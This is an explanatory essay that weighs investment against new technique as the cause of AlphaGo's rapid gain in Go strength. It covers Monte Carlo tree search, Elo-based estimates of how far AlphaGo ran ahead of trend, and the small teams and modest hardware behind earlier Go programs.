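# Did investment or a new technique produce AlphaGo's jump in strength?

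## Computer Go, AlphaGo and the two explanations

AlphaGo is a series of computer programs that play the board game Go. DeepMind, a London company, began the project around 2014, the year Google bought it. At the time, the best Go programs played like strong amateurs and needed a head start of several moves to have a chance against a professional. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, about ten years earlier than most specialists had expected. By October 2017 DeepMind had a version that won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

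Writers on the pace of AI progress disagree about why AlphaGo's jump in strength happened so fast. Some credit the people, money, computing power and data that a rich company put into a problem on which others had spent very little. Others credit technique, above all the combination of neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search. To weigh the two explanations, it helps to know what makes Go hard, how players measure strength, and what AlphaGo did that earlier programs did not.

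### Why Go was hard for programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. The player who encloses more territory wins, and White gets a few extra points for moving second.

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on the methods behind game-playing programs, gives the usual comparison of Go with chess: about 250 possible moves in a typical position against 35, games of about 250 moves against 80, and some 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions against 10⁴⁷. These differences explain less of Go's difficulty for computers than they seem to, because no computer can search chess to the end either, as *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (Igami, 2017) points out, yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue looked ahead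 a limited number of moves and then scored the resulting positions with an evaluation function, a weighted sum of some 8,000 features of the board. This works well in chess because just adding up the values of the pieces (1 for a pawn, 9 for a queen) gives a fair idea of who is winning.

Go has no such count, because strong players rarely capture much and the worth of a stone depends on how it works with other stones, often much later in the game. Nobody found a formula that judged territory both well and quickly. The available formulas were slow, so programmers limited the search to a few moves that looked plausible by rule of thumb, which left out too many good moves. GNU Go, the best-known program of this type, played at about 10 kyu.

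### Ranks, stones and Elo

Kyu are the learners' ranks and count down from 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu. The amateur dan ranks come next and count up from 1 to 7, followed by the professional dan ranks from 1 to 9. Among amateurs, a gap of one rank corresponds to one handicap stone, which is a free move at the start, so a 3 dan amateur who gives a 1 dan amateur two stones should win about half the games. Professional ranks are much closer together, at perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone each, so the range from 1 to 9 dan professional spans only two or three stones.

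The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results against each other. On the standard version of the scale, a player rated D points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available points. A lead of 230 gives 79%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo equates one amateur stone with about 230 Elo, while the European Go Federation puts 100 points between neighbouring amateur ranks. Under the Federation's model, a 1 kyu player should beat a 2 kyu player 71% of the time, compared with 83% under the American Go Association's model. A rating is therefore meaningful only in comparison with others on the same list.

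### Monte Carlo tree search

Researchers got around the missing evaluation function by using random games instead. In 1993 the physicist Bernd Brügmann wrote a program for a small 9 by 9 board that judged a move by playing many random games from it and counting the wins. It played poorly, though better than chance, and most people in the field considered it a curiosity. In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom combined random games with a growing tree of continuations to create Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS.

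An MCTS program repeats a short routine thousands of times before each move. Starting from the current position, it goes down the tree it has built so far, choosing a branch at each step. At the edge of the tree, it adds a new position. From there it plays a quick game to the end, called a playout, with random or nearly random moves for both sides. Then it updates the number of visits and wins at every position along the path. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest win rate, because a high win rate may rest on a handful of games.

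The choice of branch matters most. The usual rule, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006, picks the move with the highest value of

w/n + C × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of visits to the move, w the number of wins among them, N the number of visits to the position from which the move starts, and C a constant that the programmer sets. The left-hand term rewards moves that have done well, and the right-hand term rewards moves that the program has hardly tried. Suppose that N is 100 and C is 1. A move with 30 wins in 50 visits scores 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90. A move with 2 wins in 5 visits scores 0.40 + 0.96 = 1.36, so the program tries it next despite its worse record. If it keeps losing, its bonus shrinks and the search returns to the better move. In this way the tree grows deep where the play looks promising and stays shallow elsewhere, without any human advice about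 what a good position looks like.

Within a few years, MCTS programs had reached 2 to 3 dan amateur, eleven or twelve ranks above GNU Go. Progress then slowed. Plaat writes that performance did not get much beyond 4 to 5 dan despite much effort. This is roughly right but slightly understates the progress, since Coulom's program Crazy Stone was rated 5 dan on the KGS Go server in January 2012 and 6 dan in March 2014.

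### What the networks added

Basic MCTS begins each search without any information about which of 250 moves are worth examining, and it evaluates positions using simulated games full of poor moves. Programmers had already reduced both problems by using small patterns of stones extracted from human games. AlphaGo replaced most of this with neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers that are tuned during training until the outputs fit a set of examples.

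A policy network estimates the probability that a good player would choose each legal move in a position. AlphaGo's search used these probabilities to scale the bonus for little-tried moves, so that it spent its early visits on plausible candidates. A value network estimates who will win from a position, which gave AlphaGo the evaluation function that earlier Go programs had lacked. AlphaGo judged each new position in the search tree by taking the equally weighted average of the value network's estimate and the result of a playout.

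DeepMind trained the first AlphaGo in stages:

1. The policy network learned to predict human moves from 160,000 games by strong players, about 28 million positions. After three weeks it picked the human's move 57% of the time in positions that it had not seen. DeepMind also trained a much cruder predictor for the playouts, which was right only 24% of the time but ran 1,500 times faster.
2. A copy of the policy network then played against versions of itself for a day, and training shifted it towards the moves that won. Plaat reports that this copy, without any search at all, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong MCTS program. The network that had only imitated humans won 11%.
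3. The value network learned from 30 million positions out of self-play games, each paired with the game's eventual winner. This took another week.

AlphaGo's search used the policy network that imitated human players, even though the self-play version was stronger. DeepMind guessed that the imitation network worked better in search because it spread probability over more moves, while the self-play version put too much on a single move. Self-play contributed to AlphaGo's strength in the match through the value network.

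All this takes a lot of computing power, both to tune the networks beforehand (training compute) and to run the program during a game (match compute). A single evaluation by the slow policy network took 3 milliseconds, a very long time by the standards of earlier programs.

### The matches

| Date | Version | Opponent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015, London | AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, 2 dan professional, European champion | 5–0 |
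| March 2016, Seoul | AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, 9 dan professional | 4–1 |
| December 2016 to January 2017, online | AlphaGo Master | Leading professionals | 60–0 |
| May 2017, Wuzhen | AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie, world number one | 3–0 |
| October 2017 (publication) | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0 |
| October 2017 (publication) | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |

Before the Fan Hui match, no program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. DeepMind kept the result quiet until its paper came out in *Nature* on 27 January 2016, six weeks before the first game in Seoul. Lee Sedol had expected to win, but he lost the first three games, won the fourth with a move to which AlphaGo's networks had given a low probability, and lost the fifth.

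Nearly all the online games were fast, with 20 or 30 seconds a move in the later stages, and three of the 60 wins were against Ke Jie. Three further wins over him in Wuzhen are a small sample for declaring a program the best player in the world. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, nevertheless settles on 2017 as a reasonable date for top human level, based on Zero's 89–11 result against Master. If Master could beat Ke Jie in more than 11% of games, then Zero should beat him more than half the time. This argument assumes that an advantage over a related program carries over to human opponents. Elo ratings rest on the same assumption, which need not hold exactly. But Master's results against professionals make it likely that it could beat Ke Jie in more than 11% of games.

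AlphaGo Zero also had a different design. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, presented it as part of a long effort to do without human expertise, which for some problems is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. Zero started from random play and saw no human games. It used a single network for both policy and value, and no playouts. The program played against itself, using search to choose each move. The network was then trained to predict the moves the search had preferred and the winners of the games, so that the next round of search began from better guesses. Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and beat Master after 40 days. It still relied heavily on search. By Plaat's account, the network playing alone was about 2,000 Elo weaker than the network with MCTS.

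The number of Elo points per stone also varies between these top-level versions. DeepMind put AlphaGo Lee three stones above AlphaGo Fan, and Master three stones above AlphaGo Lee. In its ratings, the first gap was 595 points and the second 1,119, or about 200 and 370 points a stone. The figure of 230 points a stone is a rule for amateurs, and conversions above that level need care.

### Investment or technique

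The argument from investment begins with Go's neglect before 2014, when people spent little on the problem compared with what capable organisations could have spent. Useful methods for a neglected problem accumulate unused, because nobody has the staff or the machines to apply them properly. The first organisation with a large budget can apply them all together, and so make at once the improvements that a busier field would have made one by one over a decade.

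AlphaGo's ingredients fit this account. Plaat says there was "no magic bullet" in it, only existing approaches that DeepMind refined and got to work together. MCTS was eight years old when the project began, and self-play was older. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a small network that learned backgammon largely by playing itself, reached world-class strength with the help of a simple search and some hand-made features. Igami argues that AlphaGo's policy and value networks are mathematically equivalent to methods that economists published in 1993 and 1994 for inferring how people make decisions over time. That equivalence does not mean the method was ready to use for Go. The economists' versions had no deep networks, and without those nobody had predicted Go moves well enough for the other ingredients to matter.

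The same history can also support the case for technique. Plaat sorts Go programs into three families. Programs with hand-written rules reached medium amateur level, those using MCTS reached strong amateur level, and those combining MCTS with neural networks passed the best humans. On this reading, strength rose when the method changed and levelled off in between, and the rise that began in 2006 did not need the backing of a company of Google's size. On this view, a larger budget for the old technique would have produced only a somewhat stronger amateur-level program. AlphaGo on a single computer lost only one of about 500 games against other programs. AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Lee with far less compute during the match, and DeepMind credited the change in algorithm.

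A new combination of old parts can be a new technique, so AlphaGo's technique could be new even though its parts were old. The dispute depends on whether a well-funded team would have made a similar leap with MCTS alone, and whether a small team could have built the combination with the means it had. Neither happened before 2015. Timing also matters. Neural networks had a poor reputation in game programming for years, and Plaat recalls students' theses that found them, as expected, too slow and too inaccurate. Graphics chips had changed that by 2013 and were getting cheaper for everyone, so part of the jump that seems due to DeepMind's spending or its idea may be due to hardware that had only recently made the approach practical.

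If AlphaGo's jump came from investment in a neglected field, it is much weaker evidence about fields where many organisations already spend heavily. Competitors in those fields adopt each improvement as soon as it is profitable, which leaves few unused ones for a newcomer. If the jump came from a new technique, heavy spending is less reason to expect smooth progress. A new method could then improve results in a crowded field as suddenly as it did in Go, and whoever had it first might be well ahead before others could copy it.

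## How far ahead of the trend AlphaGo was

The larger AlphaGo's jump was, the more there is for investment or a new technique to explain. One way to measure the jump is to count the years Go programs would have needed to reach the same strength at their earlier rate of progress. Estimates range from almost none for the version that beat Fan Hui to about ten years for AlphaGo Zero. Confusing two rating scales can inflate the AlphaGo Zero estimate to more than thirty years.

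### The trend before 2015

Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, and that faster hardware accounted for roughly half of the gain, though the evidence is uneven. Until 2000, the winner of the Ing Cup, a computer Go competition, played young trainees of about 6 dan amateur strength, for prizes that grew as the program's handicap shrank. Programs gained a little under a stone a year in these games, but the gains came in jumps. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change over another three.

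The figures are better from the late 2000s, when many programs were playing people regularly on the KGS server. A version of the program Zen gained close to one dan a year there between 2009 and 2013. For earlier years Grace had to use informed guesses, including those of the programmer David Fotland, who warned that the early data were poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments. The KGS ratings are also imperfect, because programmers could use any hardware and tended to use bigger machines for important competitions.

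Progress was also less even than a thirty-year average suggests. The first MCTS programs improved much faster than a stone a year. By 2012 the best programs were at about 4 to 5 dan amateur, and then progress slowed. Crazy Stone took 26 months to get from 5 dan to 6 dan on KGS. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written just before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage (2016) noted the same slowdown in the highest rank any program had reached on KGS. By 2015, then, AlphaGo's rivals had fallen behind the long-run trend, so its lead over them was larger than its lead over the trend.

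### Christiano's estimate

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI, argued about the size of AlphaGo's jump in September 2021. Christiano expects technologies to improve gradually once many people invest in them, and he thought Yudkowsky was overrating AlphaGo. In the transcript of their discussion with Cotra, his estimate of the jump's size changed as he went along.

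Christiano first measured the lead in stones. He put AlphaGo Fan four or five stones above the best programs of 2012, which it followed by about four years. Extra match compute explained one of those stones, so AlphaGo Fan was roughly on a trend of one stone a year. AlphaGo Zero was about eight stones stronger than AlphaGo Fan, which put it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. Christiano attributed three of those stones to compute. He suggested a lead of six years, then lowered that to about five because he suspected that DeepMind's way of rating its programs overstated the margin.

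Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a unit of strength, since someone who searched the past for a convenient unit could make a surprising history seem predictable. He asked what the chess graph would look like if it measured strength in pawn handicaps, and whether professional ranks are close together in Elo or only in handicap stones. If they are close only in stones, measuring in stones makes the last part of the rise look smaller than it was. He considered the jump from 5 dan amateur to 9 dan professional huge for four years. He also doubted the original 5 dan rank, which programs might have earned only under narrow conditions such as particular time limits.

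Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant a fixed amount of Elo, the difference that one stone makes among amateurs, which he applied all the way up the scale. Nor could hindsight have shaped the trend line, because the graph was older than AlphaGo. Yudkowsky accepted the definition. Christiano then redid the sum directly in Elo, with a gap of about 3,200 points between the 2012 program and the final one and an earlier rate of about 200 points a year:

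3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule

He called the final program AlphaZero, but the paper he linked to is about AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero is a later program that also plays chess and shogi.

Christiano subtracted at least two years from the 11 for match hardware and some more for inflated self-play ratings, which left seven to nine. The hardware deduction should cover only improvement beyond the usual growth, since the trend already includes faster machines. He later edited his message to say that his best guess, all things considered, was probably ten years, and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

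Switching from stones to Elo explains little of the increase in his estimate from five years to ten. At 230 Elo a stone, 3,200 points is about 14 stones. A trend of one stone a year would have added five between 2012 and 2017, which leaves a lead of nine stones, or nine years at that rate. That was already within his first range of seven to ten. He then assumed a slower trend of 200 points a year instead of 230, which added two years, and made a smaller deduction for compute, which added another.

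### The lead of each version

Christiano did not name the 2012 program, but the gap he gave fits Crazy Stone, which is rated about 1,900 on a chart that DeepMind (2017) published with AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) lists ratings for all four AlphaGo versions, which allows the same calculation for each, before any deduction for hardware or self-play.

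| Version | Elo | Points above Crazy Stone | Years of progress at 200 a year | Years since 2012 | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 1,244 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 1,839 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 2,958 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | 3,285 | 16 | 5 | 11 |

The table follows Christiano in dating Crazy Stone to 2012. But Crazy Stone's rating comes from a tournament that DeepMind ran for its 2016 paper. If DeepMind used an up-to-date version, the right starting year is about 2015, and every lead in the last column would be three years longer.

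AlphaGo Fan's lead was modest, and part of it came from running on many machines at once. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reports that this version won 77% of its games against AlphaGo on a single machine. By the Elo formula, that is an advantage of about 210 points, or one year of the trend, as Christiano had assumed. Brundage would deduct more for hardware, because the single machine had eight graphics chips. He reads DeepMind's own tests as showing that with one chip AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. He adds that an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016, the month DeepMind published, so the nearest rival was already closer than DeepMind's comparison suggested.

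DeepMind also tested AlphaGo in handicap games, which measure strength in stones directly, without converting from Elo. The single-machine version gave Crazy Stone four free moves and still won 77% of the games, so it was about five stones stronger. The version that played Fan Hui was perhaps one stone stronger than that. If DeepMind was right to put AlphaGo Lee three stones above the Fan Hui version and Master another three above AlphaGo Lee, Master was about 12 stones above Crazy Stone. The trend from 2012 would have produced a gain of five, so Master was still seven years ahead of the trend when measured in stones, the unit that Yudkowsky suspected of making the jump look small.

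By either count, AlphaGo gained most of its final lead over the trend after it beat the professional Fan Hui, although that victory drew more attention than the later improvement. In the table, the lead grows from three years to eleven in two calendar years.

### Two scales and a soft top

A different trend line seems to give a much longer lead. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), a study of what faster computers contributed in five fields, calculated that Go programs had gained an average of 84 Elo a year since the 1970s. At that rate, gaining 3,200 points would take 38 years, and AlphaGo Zero was 33 years ahead of the trend.

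Most of the difference disappears once both numbers are on one scale. Thompson and colleagues inferred each program's rank from its human opponents and the handicaps, then converted the ranks to Elo using the European Go Federation's table, which has 100 points per rank. Christiano's 3,200 points are on DeepMind's scale, which has about 230 per rank. A gain of 84 points a year on the Federation's scale is 0.84 of a rank, or about 193 points on DeepMind's scale. That is almost exactly Christiano's 200, and it gives a lead of about 12 years. Both trends are also close to Grace's stone a year.

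The average of 84 is also a flawed baseline because the series behind it apparently includes AlphaGo Zero. Including the jump in the trend makes the jump look smaller than it was. Without the AlphaGo versions, the trend line would probably be flatter and AlphaGo's lead longer.

After 2012, progress slowed to one rank in 26 months, or about 106 points a year on DeepMind's scale. At that pace, gaining 3,200 points would have taken 30 years. This figure is a weak basis for a forecast because it comes from one program climbing one rank, but it shows how much the estimate depends on whether the slowdown was temporary.

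AlphaGo Zero's rating is also uncertain, because its results against related programs may exaggerate its strength against other opponents. To address this "self-play bias", Silver and colleagues tied the scale to human play by including the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation. Those matches comprised only ten games, all played by the two weaker versions. The 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero rests only on games among programs.

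Gaps of that size are also hard to measure. A player 1,119 points behind, as AlphaGo Lee was behind Master, should win about one game in 630, so a tournament of ordinary length may contain no such win. For the same reason, a score of 100 to 0 shows that the gap is large but not how large. *Truth from Zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players, but the exact margin is unreliable because people and programs mostly earned these ratings in separate pools of games. If half of the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero were an artefact, the lead in the table would fall from eleven years to about eight, before any deduction for hardware.

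### What people had forecast

DeepMind's 2016 paper says that a win over a professional had seemed at least a decade away. One source of this belief was Rémi Coulom, Crazy Stone's programmer, who had estimated ten years in *Wired* in 2014. Other people expected it sooner, and Brundage collected several of their forecasts. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend at the time and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was one year too early. In early 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. According to the game developer Alex Champandard, specialists at a meeting about a year before AlphaGo's win agreed that a concerted effort by Google or somebody else could speed up progress.

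Brundage concludes that DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo came a decade early was based on a few casual remarks, since nobody had polled experts properly. Christiano says that DeepMind's marketers could always find an expert who had made a bad forecast.

But Coulom's forecast looks reasonable given the progress of his own program, Crazy Stone. In March 2014 it was at 6 dan amateur, about four or five stones short of the best professionals. At the long-run rate of one stone a year, programs would have closed that gap in 2018 or 2019. At Crazy Stone's recent pace, they would have closed it between 2022 and 2025, which roughly matches Coulom's forecast of ten years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, two or three years ahead of the long-run trend and six to nine years ahead of the recent one. Yamashita made his forecast before the slowdown, and he came close to the right date only because DeepMind's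 effort made up for several slow years that his trend line did not include.

All these forecasts were about when programs would catch up with people. They could not show how far a program would surpass human level within the next eighteen months, which is where AlphaGo departed most from the trend.

### Progress inside DeepMind

Outsiders saw AlphaGo at only a few points in its development, and learned of the first several months late, so even steady improvement would have looked like a series of jumps. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of notes on the debate, asks whether DeepMind also saw a jump internally, and how good the team's second-best design was. If the team discarded many weaker designs on the way to AlphaGo, its own record of progress might be much smoother than the public one.

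Some evidence suggests that AlphaGo improved quickly but at a fairly even rate. A 2015 paper by four members of the later AlphaGo team described a network, trained only by imitation, that beat Pachi in 11% of games. That network was a clear intermediate step, about 660 Elo weaker than AlphaGo's self-play network. AlphaGo then gained 595 points in the five months between its matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, and 1,119 in the nine or ten months between the Lee Sedol match and Master's first online games. Both gains come to about 120 points a month, some seven times the long-run rate. At that pace, AlphaGo would have been at Crazy Stone's level around the end of 2014, not long after the project began. This is only a projection, but it fits rapid, steady improvement without a single breakthrough.

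DeepMind's tests of individual design changes suggest the opposite. To find out why AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of games. Using a residual network added over 600 Elo. This design, taken from image recognition, has shortcuts between layers that make very deep networks easier to train. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Each change added as much Elo as three years of the earlier trend, so if the team made them one at a time, its internal graph probably had visible steps. Yudkowsky, whom Issawiki quotes, expects this pattern. He thinks AlphaGo contained little new technology compared with what came before, but that small technical differences can still produce a sharp break in playing strength.

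AlphaGo Zero's training provides little evidence for either side. Its strength rose smoothly, without the setbacks that earlier research had led people to expect, but the whole rise took only a few weeks, so it would look like a vertical line on a graph measured in years.

Dated ratings of DeepMind's internal versions, including abandoned ones, could show how steadily AlphaGo improved, but not why it improved so fast. DeepMind gained more than 1,700 rating points in under fifteen months, while other programmers had been gaining about 200 a year or less.

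## The people, money and machines behind Go programs before AlphaGo

Few programmers worked on Go before AlphaGo. Of the 14 Go programs that Grace classified by origin in 2013, nine came from individuals or pairs and five from university groups. The nine included Zen and Crazy Stone, the leading programs in the years before AlphaGo. Brundage estimates that AlphaGo's team had 15 to 20 people, and knew of no earlier Go program with nearly as many.

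A list of authors can understate what went into a program. Grace notes that even when a chess project belongs to one person, outsiders cannot tell how much time that person spends on it, or how many of its ideas come from a wider community. Go programmers shared many ideas. Others built Monte Carlo tree search into their programs soon after Coulom published it, and Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues (2010), in *Current Frontiers in Computer Go*, found many similarities and few differences between the best programs. Someone who started alone in 2010 could read about the methods the leading programs used.

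### Seven programs and their makers

A dash marks a gap in the records.

| Program | People | Active | Who paid | Tournament hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Rémi Coulom | From July 2005, with a break of nearly two years before 2010 | University post, public computing grid, later a commercial licence | 4 cores in 2006, 64 in 2014 |
| Zen | Yoji Ojima; Hideki Kato for hardware | By 2009 | Sales; Kato provided machines | 26 cores in 2010 and 2012, 64 in 2015 |
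| MoGo | About ten over several years | From 2006 | French public research bodies | 150 cores in 2010 |
| Fuego | Five in 2009 | By 2008 | University of Alberta, with help from IBM | 64 cores in 2009, 56 in 2010 |
| Pachi | One or two | By 2011 | — | — |
| Many Faces of Go | David Fotland | From 1981 | Sales through his own company | 12 cores in 2010 |
| Aya | Hiroshi Yamashita | By 2000 | — | Two PCs in 2013 |

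The International Computer Games Association's tournament records list Coulom as the only author of Crazy Stone. He began the program after taking a job at the University of Lille, where he was advising a master's student who wanted to write a Go program. Six months later it won its first tournament. Coulom gave the early version away and relied on public machines for development. On the program's web page, he thanks Grid'5000, a research computing network supported by the French research ministry and public institutes.

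Crazy Stone won the UEC Cup, a yearly computer Go tournament in Tokyo, in 2007 and 2008. But MoGo's matches against people got more publicity, and Coulom, who had invented the field's main technique, felt that neither the public nor his university gave him enough credit. So he stopped working on Go for nearly two years, and because Crazy Stone had no other programmer, its development stopped too. He came back in 2010, when Unbalance, a Japanese game company, made a modest offer to license the program.

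Yizao Wang began MoGo as an internship project at INRIA, France's national computing institute, and the École Polytechnique. ICGA names Sylvain Gelly, Rémi Munos and Olivier Teytaud as his colleagues on the project. In *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, Wang and Gelly describe MoGo as the first Go program to use the rule for choosing branches that Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006. According to computer-go.info, a site that records matches between people and programs, three newcomers later improved MoGo with Teytaud, two others helped to analyse how well it ran on parallel machines, and Coulom, a rival, also helped. LRI's *MoGo* (2006), the page of the Paris laboratory where Gelly worked, lists one more contributor, which brings the total to about ten people besides Coulom. They joined at different times, and some contributed little.

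The University of Alberta's program, Fuego, had a more settled team. *Fuego at the Computer Olympiad in Pamplona 2009* (Müller, 2009) lists Markus Enzenberger as creator and lead programmer, Broderick Arneson as a second programmer, and Müller himself as team leader, programmer and author of the opening book. Two IBM researchers, Richard Segal and Gerald Tesauro, who was known for TD-Gammon, wrote the part that let Fuego run on several computers at once. IBM also provided eight machines with eight cores each. Fuego won the 9 by 9 competition and came second to Zen on the full board. The full-board version still used knowledge from Explorer, an older academic program in the classical style, to discard weak moves.

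Ojima wrote Zen and Kato provided the machines, according to American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012). Kato also wrote his own Go program, Fudo Go, which had run on a set of Sony PlayStations before he moved it to six ordinary PCs for the 2009 Olympiad, where Müller's team played against it.

Fotland had worked on Go for longer than any of them. Chess Programming Wiki's *David Fotland* dates Many Faces of Go to 1981 and describes its later engine as a mixture of hand-written knowledge and MCTS. The program won the full-board gold medal at the Olympiad in 2008. Fotland and the other leading programmers of the 1980s and 1990s had to be strong players because they wrote the knowledge in their programs by hand. MCTS made it less necessary for programmers to play well. In *Crazystone*, a Go forum thread where Coulom posts as Rémi, his profile shows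 a rank of only 4 kyu, yet his program reached 6 dan.

The records contain less about the other two programs, Aya and Pachi. ICGA's *Aya* shows that Yamashita's program entered Olympiads from 2000 to 2013, and Grace attributes the program to one or two people. Pachi, a Czech program, took bronze on a 13 by 13 board in 2011, according to ICGA's *16th Computer Olympiad, Go (13x13)*.

The larger groups were loosely organised. ICGA's *GNU Go* lists six authors and mentions many more contributors. That program relied on hand-written rules, which fell behind once MCTS arrived. CGI Lab, at National Chiao Tung University in Taiwan, built its program partly through master's theses, including two in 2013 and 2014. A university can run such a project cheaply, but its student programmers leave when they graduate.

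### The machines they used

The strongest programs often ran on the smaller machines. ICGA's *15th Computer Olympiad, Go* shows three programs tied with six wins out of seven in 2010: Erica on 8 cores, Many Faces of Go on 12 and Zen on 26. MoGo had 150 cores and came fourth, Fuego had 56 and came fifth, and Nomitan had 100 and lost every game. Grace's evidence suggests that each doubling of computing power added roughly 100 Elo, so MoGo's hardware should have given it an advantage of about 400 points over Erica. The actual advantage was smaller, because returns diminished as machines grew and clusters without fast shared memory gained less from each doubling. Seven games per program are too few to measure strength precisely, but they show that a good programmer with one computer could compete for the gold medal.

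The pattern was similar in July 2015, three months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui. ICGA's *18th Computer Olympiad, Go* lists Zen with a perfect score, running on seven processors with 64 cores in total. CGI Lab's program used 60 processors and came fourth. Oakfoam, the only one of the seven entrants listed with a graphics chip, finished last.

In a brief search in early 2016, Brundage found no Go program running on a cluster of more than about 36 CPUs, but the Olympiad records list larger ones. Besides the 60 processors in 2015, ICGA's *17th Computer Olympiad, Go (9x9)* lists 80 processors for the German program Gomorra in 2013. Brundage's figure is a better guide to the strongest programs than to the whole field. University groups could use research clusters, while the leading independent programmers mostly used equipment anyone could buy.

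The hardware behind Zen, the leading independent program, also grew slowly. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the computing power used by Go programs doubled every year on average from 1990, which would mean 32-fold growth between 2010 and 2015. In that time Zen went from 26 cores to 64, about two and a half times as many. Each new core would have had to be 13 times as fast as an old one to make up the difference, and none was. The gap is probably so large partly because the estimate covers all kinds of program and apparently includes AlphaGo, whose hardware would raise the average.

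The computer maker Bull lent MoGo a 256-core cluster for four games against Catalin Taranu, a 5 dan professional. According to computer-go.info, the cluster worked throughout only two of the games. It failed partway through the other two, and MoGo had to continue on an ordinary four-core computer. A few teams borrowed supercomputers, but only for particular events, so they could not use them for months of experiments between tournaments, as a team with its own machines could.

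In 2014 the programmers said that a program's strength depended almost entirely on the quality of its code, and they did not think they were mainly short of computing power. That judgement was reasonable for MCTS, given results like those of 2010. But it applied poorly to methods that needed a lot of computing power to train a network before the first game, which hardly any of the tournament programs had yet used.

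### Prizes and sales

The biggest organised incentive was the prize money in the Ing Cup's games against young trainees. A tournament table from Smart Games, Fotland's company, lists the Ing event every year from 1987 to 2000. Grace gives the handicaps but not the prize sums. The large prizes for small handicaps were hard to win in time, and the programs that could have won them came after the offer had ended. When the record stood at 13 stones, a program gaining a little under a stone a year needed more than 13 further years to play a trainee on even terms, but the whole series lasted only 13 years.

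Other tournaments continued after the Ing series ended, and participation did not collapse immediately. University of Alberta's *Computer Go Tournament Results* shows 16 entrants in the last two big events of 1999 and 18 at an event in Seoul in 2001. The Olympiads that followed were smaller. Their full-board competition had 5 entrants in 2002, 13 in 2008 and 7 in 2015, and its winners received medals. The two finalists at the UEC Cup earned a handicap match against a professional. Coulom valued the publicity from such matches but considered games against other programs the real competition.

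Programs earned some income from sales. Around 2010 the world market for Go software was worth about a million dollars, and Unbalance had about a third of it. One customer on the forum said Crazy Stone cost $80, and at that price a million dollars would buy 12,500 copies. Publishers, shops and programmers shared this money, which could support a few people but not a research group with its own cluster.

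Programmers also had little commercial reason to aim for the level of the best professionals, because a 5 dan program could already beat most of the people who bought it. Coulom, posting as Rémi, told the forum that the main difference in the new Japanese edition of Crazy Stone was a set of weak levels that played much more like a human. An opponent that makes believable mistakes is more useful to an ordinary player than one that can beat Lee Sedol, and work on making those mistakes believable does little to help a program reach that strength.

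### Was Go neglected?

Computer Go received plenty of attention from researchers and the technical press before AlphaGo. Albert Zobrist wrote a doctoral dissertation on the subject in 1970, and academic work continued for the next four decades. The University of Alberta's *Computer Go Research* includes Müller's 35-page survey of the field, published in 2002 in *Artificial Intelligence*, a leading journal. *The Computational Intelligence of MoGo Revealed in Taiwan's Computer Go Tournaments* describes a series of games that the National University of Tainan held in 2008 to promote research, inviting eight amateurs and a 9 dan professional to play the program MoGo. The university also lists matches between people and programs at large engineering conferences from 2010 to 2012. In the technical press, IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* described a method that had succeeded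 in chess, checkers and Othello but not in Go.

Able people from outside the field had also looked at the problem. Tesauro came to Fuego after TD-Gammon. In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, expected a machine to beat the best players in about ten years. He thought it would search as chess programs do, with no significant role for Monte Carlo methods. Thompson and colleagues conclude that chess and Go both attracted "substantial attention from computer scientists". It would therefore be wrong to call Go neglected if that means nobody capable had thought about it.

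The seven programs in the table had about twenty people between them, close to Brundage's figure for AlphaGo alone. But those twenty were spread across five countries and at least ten years, and several were students or academics with other duties. Even Facebook, which started a Go program shortly before AlphaGo's first win became public, had only one or two people on it.

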